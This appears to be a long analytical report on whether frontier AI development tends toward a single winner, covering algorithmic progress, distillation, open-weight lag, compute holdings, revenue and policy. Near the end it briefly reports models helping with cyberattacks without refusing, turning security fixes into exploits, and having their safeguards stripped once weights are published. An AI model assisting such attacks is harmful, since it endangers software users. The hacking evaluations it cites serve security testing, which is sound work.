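Even a published algorithm may help a large developer more than a small one, as the estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggested. According to earlier research, algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of that gain by training small models with and without the period's main innovations. Together, the innovations made training these models less than ten times more efficient.

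They then compared two designs at several sizes. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the basis of today's language models, and the LSTM is its predecessor. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend is extended to the compute of 2023, the LSTM would need several hundred times as much. By this estimate, better algorithms made training about 3,360 times more efficient over the period for a large developer, but only about 20 times for someone training with 10^16 operations.

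A 20-fold gain in 11 years is about 31% a year. In the earlier model, the developer with a fixed budget gained 2.8-fold a year, which is probably far too high if its compute never grows.

The coefficients that Mertens and colleagues report for major developers fit this pattern. They imply that shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 50 for 61 large models, and by 1.7 for 61 small ones. Both estimates are imprecise because they rest on so few models, and there could have been no shared progress for the small ones.

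A serious follower already trains large Transformers, so the result is less alarming for it. The horizon elasticities used to estimate its lag come from such models and already include the gain from using Transformers at scale. A new algorithm whose benefits also grow with scale would widen the gap in horizons. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an algorithm might look unimpressive in small experiments, so a developer with little compute might not recognize it. In the extreme case where all algorithmic progress depends on scale, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has to wait until its own compute has grown tenfold. If its compute grows fivefold a year, that takes 17 months instead of just under ten.

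This is an upper limit. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. The experiments also didn't cover better data or reinforcement learning.

### Copying ideas and hiring people

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compensate for the gap. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

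Followers could invent better algorithms than the leaders. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has produced several good ones, and a shortage of chips gives a company reason to try risky ideas that save compute. But testing ideas takes compute too, and the leaders can hire almost anyone. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

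Copying an advance is easier than making it first. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. DeepMind had not yet published the details. On one measure of accuracy, the team's version scored 80% and the original 90%. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months. Knowing that an approach works saves a follower from spending money on approaches that don't.

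Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that algorithms had come to spread mainly through people changing employers. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce noncompete agreements, although trade-secret law still applies. A researcher who moves can tell a new employer which experiments failed, information that published papers are unlikely to include.

Copying and hiring don't clearly favour the follower, because the leader reads the same papers and often recruits from its rivals. Even a follower that learned every secret on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from doing research. Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

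### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation looks more promising. A follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The follower pays only for the answers and a comparatively short training run, because the leader has already paid to develop the skill. DeepSeek transferred much of the reasoning ability of its R1 model to smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens.

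| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI estimates could amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used.

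Distillation saves much more compute on some skills than on others. For the distilled Qwen models, it cut the compute needed several-fold on the science questions and over a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold, and the six-month lag from the earlier formula falls to about three months.

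The leader can hinder distillation by banning customers who seem to be collecting training data, or by keeping its strongest model in-house. A follower can't start distilling a model until it has access to it, so each month the leader withholds the model delays the follower by a month. Followers also can't acquire every skill by training on copied answers. Working reliably through long tasks typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning, for which a follower needs its own training environments and chips. This limit matters especially for task horizons, because the longer the task, the more an agent needs to recover from its own mistakes.

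Open weights help a follower even more than a model's answers do. When a developer publishes a model's weights, rivals can run the model, study it and continue training it without paying for the original training run. Publishing them is a business decision, and it can change quickly. Baidu moved to open weights after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but in 2026 Meta released its leading model, Muse Spark, without the weights.

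### How far behind the followers are

Most measures of the lag compare the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind. The lag is how long ago the best model of any kind was at the open-weight model's current level. Epoch AI uses its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026, with older closed models. Lyptus Research measured the lag by task horizon, using 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder.

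| Measure | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Capability index, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Task horizon on hacking tasks, Lyptus Research | Models up to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Index of hacking skills, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
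| Assembling furniture from photographs, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The lag rose to six months when the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's. Both figures may be too low, since developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public benchmarks and leading companies don't release everything they have.

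A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier on another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, but the best closed model available when it came out scored 60.

AISI's results are more relevant to long tasks. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI's tests in 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. This suggests a longer lag on longer tasks, although AISI had only a few such networks and calls this the weaker evidence.

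The narrower gap may not last. It dates from before there was any open-weight equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. According to The Decoder, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in tests by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

The best open models were 5.7 months behind the best closed ones on Lyptus's tasks. Horizons on those tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the open models' horizon was about half as long. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens made a bigger difference, lengthening its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. If open models respond similarly, a customer could close the gap with closed models by giving a cheap open model about two and a half times as many tokens. Fogelson and colleagues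 reported a much smaller return on inference compute for METR's tasks, so the larger return here may be peculiar to hacking, where an agent can try many approaches and check whether each one worked.

The earlier formula gave a lag of six to ten months for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, and about a year if developers shared no algorithms. The measured lags are mostly between three and seven months, and Zhipu probably has much less than a tenth of the leader's compute. Unless the benchmarks greatly overstate how capable open models are, a good deal of knowledge must be reaching the followers.

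In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the capability index in January 2026, slightly below the 150 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Its estimated training compute was 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh of a speculative estimate for GPT-5. Shared algorithmic progress of 3.4-fold a year explains less than a factor of two of that difference, which leaves about a factor of six. Distillation could explain the rest, as could Moonshot's own innovations, tuning to benchmarks, or an error in the GPT-5 estimate.

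### Competing in one field

A follower can compete in some areas without matching the leader at everything. Pilz and colleagues report that by 2023 small models were outperforming GPT-4 in niches such as finance, coding assistance and role-play, although they were far worse in general. Some valuable systems also need little compute. The first AlphaFold used about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3. Distillation also saves the most when the follower wants only a narrow skill.

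A follower can protect a niche with private data. An insurer's records of disputed claims, for example, may teach a model things that public text doesn't. Better agent software can also help, as the systems that split tasks and check each step showed, and a firm that sells such software can switch to whichever model is cheapest. Some customers want to run the model on their own machines to keep their data in-house, and a leader that offers its model only as an online service can't sell to them.

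Followers' agents are much cheaper than leaders' on work that both can do. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1.

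The main objection to specializing is that general models improve and take over the niches. Longer horizons could speed this up, because a month-long project usually spans several fields. An agent that builds a medical device has to write software, read regulations and deal with suppliers, and a specialist in only one of these will get stuck. Specialists can keep the leader from collecting nearly all the revenue as long as customers buy narrow tasks, but they don't prevent it from having the best general system.

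### Policies that narrow or widen the gap

Governments could force a leader to share its methods. In 1956, a settlement with the US government required the telephone monopoly Bell to license its existing patents without charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation by other firms, but not in telephone equipment, where Bell could still shut competitors out. By analogy, forcing an AI leader to license its methods would achieve little if the leader could still tie its agent to widely used office software.

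Compulsory sharing also reduces the reward for research, and it is slow to impose. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won a ruling in August 2024. If task horizons doubled every four months, they would double 11 times in that period.

Publicly owned computers are a more direct remedy for a compute gap. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed for three months, they could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, which is three times the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.5 and a quarter of GPT-5's. That would be enough for a respectable follower, but it would take the whole machine and leave nothing for experiments, which use most of a frontier developer's compute. Companies, meanwhile, are building data centres with millions of chips.

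Followers could also pool their resources. Ten developers that each have a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader by training one model together. In 1987, 14 American chip makers and the US government founded a joint research organization called Sematech. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that Sematech cut its members' research spending by about 9%, probably because they stopped duplicating each other's work. But MiniMax and Zhipu would still have had less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute after a merger. And a joint project large enough to overtake the leader might become the new single winner.

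Export controls make it harder for followers to keep up. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. If the controls limited a follower's compute to doubling each year while the leader's grew fivefold, and both improved their algorithms 3.5-fold a year, the follower would fall nearly four months further behind each year.

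In practice, Chinese developers can get around export controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and China may eventually make competitive chips itself. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, but is much less sure about what happens after that. Because many of the best open-weight models come from China, a policy that holds Chinese developers back also protects American leaders from some of their cheapest competitors.

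The strongest argument for accepting that drawback is that dangerous skills spread through the same channels as useful ones. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. In the joint test, Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. Once a company publishes a model's weights, AISI notes, it can no longer monitor users, block them or withdraw the model, as it can with a closed model, and anyone can remove the safeguards.

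Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to encounter most dangerous capabilities first, which gives them some time to warn others and build defences before smaller developers catch up. Software companies can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. For hacking, that head start is four to seven months by AISI's measurements, and any policy that helps followers catch up sooner would shorten it. In biology a head start may help less, because even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

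## How the prediction compares with the record of the leading developers

If one developer were on its way to taking the whole market for frontier AI, the developer with the most compute should by now have the best model, and its leads should be lasting longer over time. Customers should be moving their spending to it, and its rivals should be giving up. A stable oligopoly can also produce some of these signs, at least for a few years, so a sign supports the winner-take-all argument only if it would be unlikely in a market with several lasting competitors.

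### Who has the most compute

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the totals for five American developers from electrical capacity, spending and other records. It expresses each total as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
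|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

(SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX.)

OpenAI's estimate is the highest, after a 17-fold increase in two years, but Google DeepMind may well have had more.

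The developers rank quite differently by how much compute they own. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world's total and nearly three times what OpenAI was using. Meta owned about 2.3 million. But about half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies, and Meta needs many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Google could put the most compute into a frontier model, but it has other profitable uses for that compute, which is one reason the best-funded developer doesn't simply outspend everyone else.

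OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute. That would put Anthropic one month behind under the earlier formula for a follower's lag, assuming shared algorithms, an elasticity of 0.454 and a horizon that doubles every four months. This is probably an overestimate, because OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, while Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on training. If Anthropic divided its chips the same way as its budget, OpenAI had only 1.2 times Anthropic's research compute, which would put Anthropic about two weeks behind.

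So we should not expect compute to produce a lasting leader among developers this evenly matched. If the developer with the best model keeps changing, that is weak evidence against the premise that compute lengthens task horizons, but much stronger evidence against the premise that one developer can always buy far more compute than the rest.

The gap in compute spending between these two companies also narrowed in 2026. Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on rented compute in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, which is close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI had planned to spend about $50 billion in all of 2026. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

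In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim reports that OpenAI had told investors its compute would give it a large advantage over Anthropic. Taekim thought Anthropic would suffer for having underestimated demand, and Anthropic did run short of chips that spring. But investors didn't reward OpenAI for having more compute at the time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened, and contrasts OpenAI's heavy spending with Anthropic's restraint.

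The case for consolidation around two developers is stronger than the case for consolidation around one. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. At that point they could grow only as fast as the chip industry, and a third developer would have trouble finding enough chips to compete.

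### Who has the best model

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest run after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

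That count includes cases where a company's new model replaced its own older one, which would also happen under a monopoly. Globaia, working from Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes from one company to another since GPT-4's release. That comes to about one every three months since GPT-4 lost the lead. (The count is approximate, because Globaia's scores differ from those in Epoch AI's own tables.)

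By a rough conversion, leads have shrunk in capability as well as in time, even though faster progress makes a lead of any given length more significant. GPT-4's year in the lead equaled 1.7 doublings of the task horizon at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. A seven-week lead equals only 0.4 doublings at a pace of one every four months.

The leading models were close in September 2026. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since early 2024, so Astra's two-point lead equalled about seven weeks of progress. The leader also depended on the task, with Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164 on software engineering and Astra setting a record in mathematics. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so this order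 may be out of date.

Task horizons would be the natural measure for this test, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the newest models are in that range. The differences between leading developers are also too small to detect with this measure. If horizons double every four months, a model seven weeks ahead of its rival has a horizon about 1.3 times as long, while the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 times the lower end.

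Compute has been a poor guide to how developers' models rank, even when the differences in compute were larger. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast from the start of that year, ranked Anthropic first of five developers for model quality but last for both compute and data. It ranked Meta third for compute and last for model quality. These rankings are one forecaster's judgment, and the compute ranking doesn't match Epoch AI's later estimates. Still, by those estimates Meta had more than 80% of Anthropic's compute but was far less successful.

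An oligopoly of companies with similar budgets and staggered releases would produce this kind of turnover. The early years of a contest that one company later wins might also produce it, if a feedback loop in research starts to matter only above some level of capability. Given the record since 2024, that loop probably hasn't started to matter yet, but it could later.

### Where the revenue goes

Revenue has concentrated in two companies rather than one. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of $105 billion in August 2026, according to You and Bye, who also cite an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was approaching $200 billion. Every other company that mainly develops models had less than $1 billion a year in its latest available figures. The split between the two leaders changed substantially in a short time.

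| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025, annualized | $1 billion | $5.5 billion | 15% |
| Start of 2026, annualized | $9 billion | $21 billion | 30% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | 45% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | 63% |
| July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion | 63% |

The figures vary in quality. Anthropic's quarterly revenue comes from its IPO prospectus, as reported by Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Interim accounts in a prospectus are usually unaudited. OpenAI's $10 billion comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. OpenAI's figures for the two earlier quarters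 are calculated from the losses, margins and growth rates in Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*, which reports on documents seen by The Wall Street Journal. The annualized figures in the first two rows extrapolate from recent sales.

Reported figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of September also differ. The company told investors it was about $50 billion, while the figure in another report was $70 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. A company that took in $10 billion over a quarter while growing by 50% a quarter would end it at about $45 billion a year, so the lower figure is much easier to believe.

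The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only the share it receives. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison, but probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would fall to OpenAI's $10 billion only if cloud companies kept 41% of everything Anthropic's customers paid.

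OpenAI's lead in compute and revenue didn't prevent Anthropic from overtaking it in revenue. At the start of 2025, OpenAI had the more famous product, more compute and 85% of the two companies' combined revenue. In February 2026 Epoch AI forecast that Anthropic could overtake it by the middle of the year, which Epoch called an aggressive extrapolation, and Anthropic did. Anthropic's share of revenue rose while it had less compute than OpenAI, and its share of compute rose afterwards, as the revenue loop predicts.

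Anthropic's share then stopped rising. The Straits Times article attributes OpenAI's recovery to better models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate work. OpenAI's larger stock of chips may have made the price cuts easier to offer. If so, its investors got some of the advantage the company had promised them.

The two companies also have different customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on businesses, and more than half of the Fortune 500 each paid it at least $100,000 in the year to September. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT users, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Economists would expect firms in an oligopoly to divide a market this way, since businesses can switch to a better coding agent without household subscribers following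 them.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI earns the profits a winner would. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about 3% of revenue. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, excluding $2.6 billion in stock compensation. These losses are consistent with the winner-take-all argument, since companies that expect a single winner have reason to sacrifice profit now, but an ordinary price war would produce the same losses.

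Anthropic earns money from customers who may be copying its models. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these probably include other AI developers training on Claude's answers. On nine months' revenue of $33 billion, that is roughly $2 billion. If much of it pays for distillation, Anthropic earns some of its income from sales that shorten its own lead.

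### Who has arrived and who has left

xAI, whose rapid rise made it the clearest case of a late entrant, is also the nearest thing to an exit. After the merger with SpaceX, it agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, together with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, half of what xAI had been using. Its own products had brought in less than $1 billion a year, so its chips may be worth far more to it in a rival's hands.

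SpaceX is expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, and in the autumn of 2026 it signed a $40 billion deal to lease more chips and servers. A developer that had lost a winner-take-all contest would rent out its chips as SpaceX has, but SpaceX may just have found a second business. A better test than the first rental will be whether it keeps training frontier models when its tenants want those chips too.

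Companies with other sources of income have stayed in frontier AI development. Meta's Llama 4 was a disappointment, yet Meta built a new laboratory, hired expensive researchers for it and set out to raise up to $95 billion from shareholders. Google announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Advertising revenue can pay for a losing model for a long time, so these companies' continued investment doesn't show that the market for models can support them.

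Smaller developers have survived on much less revenue. France's Mistral was among those earning less than $1 billion a year. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, including indirect gains in cloud services and advertising, yet their best models are only a few months behind. DeepSeek was nearing a $12 billion funding round in October 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which shows that investors still expect followers to be worth something. But small firms can survive in a winner-take-all market, so their survival is little evidence about competition at the top.

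OpenAI has large losses and no parent company to cover them. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, which would cover roughly 11 quarters of operating losses at the third quarter's rate, ignoring other uses of cash. In its next round, it first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then settled for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after AI shares fell sharply. It had received about $11 billion by 6 November, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. That is about one quarter's operating loss. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027.

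Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Its shares sold at $83 in the IPO and opened at $111.50, which led to headlines about a $2 trillion company. They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

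These two valuations are equally compatible with an oligopoly and with a single winner. Investors might pay these prices because they expect both companies to last. But they would pay the same prices if they were certain that one of the two would be worth $3 trillion and the other nothing, and gave Anthropic a 58% chance of winning and OpenAI 42%. Anthropic would then be valued at about $1.75 trillion and OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion.

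### Restricted releases, pauses and rented chips

This comparison includes only models that outsiders can see or buy, and developers now withhold some of their best work. Anthropic's November release, for example, came in two variants of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but only vetted organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can use Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

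A company could therefore be further ahead than it appears in public rankings. Restricting access to the best system also makes its developer less likely to earn the most revenue, because most customers choose among the models on general sale, where the gap between companies may be smaller.

Developers also paused some of their training in 2026 over safety concerns, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day of the listing he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary". A developer with a seven-week lead would lose first place if it stopped for two months while its rivals continued. If every developer halved its pace instead, the same lead would last 14 weeks. A change of leader after a pause may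 therefore reflect differences in caution rather than compute, and an agreed slowdown could make a small lead look as if it were growing.

The prediction is even harder to test because developers buy compute from each other. Anthropic's suppliers include Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and SpaceX, so even if Anthropic won every customer from Google's models, Google would still collect part of what those customers paid. The prospectus lists $900.9 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that sum, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, compared with about $68 billion for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Google and Microsoft were also among the partners due to buy Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing.

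These arrangements let a follower close a compute gap quickly. Anthropic got the chips in Colossus 1 through a single contract, and they equal a quarter of all the compute it was using at the end of 2025. But such arrangements also make a developer dependent on its competitors. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two thirds of the world's AI compute. If one of them wanted the chips for its own model, it could decline to renew a lease, and a leading developer that had rented them would lose whatever part of its lead depended on them.

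### The four predictions beside the record

| Prediction | Observation | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer with the most compute has the best model | OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, and the lead in models kept changing | Compute alone doesn't decide the order of developers of similar size | What would happen if one developer had ten times as much as the next |
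| Its lead lengthens | GPT-4 led for about a year, and the median leader since then for seven weeks | Public leads have become shorter since 2023 | How far ahead unreleased models are, or whether automated research will later widen the gap |
| Revenue concentrates on it | Two companies earn over half of the industry's revenue. Anthropic's share of their total rose from 15% to 63%, then levelled off | An early leader in revenue and compute can lose its place within 18 months | Whether the present split will last, or how large it would be under the same accounting rules |
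| Rivals drop out | xAI merged with SpaceX and rents chips to Anthropic, while Meta, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek continue to raise money | Losses haven't yet forced any of the five largest developers to stop | Which of them could survive on revenue from their models alone |
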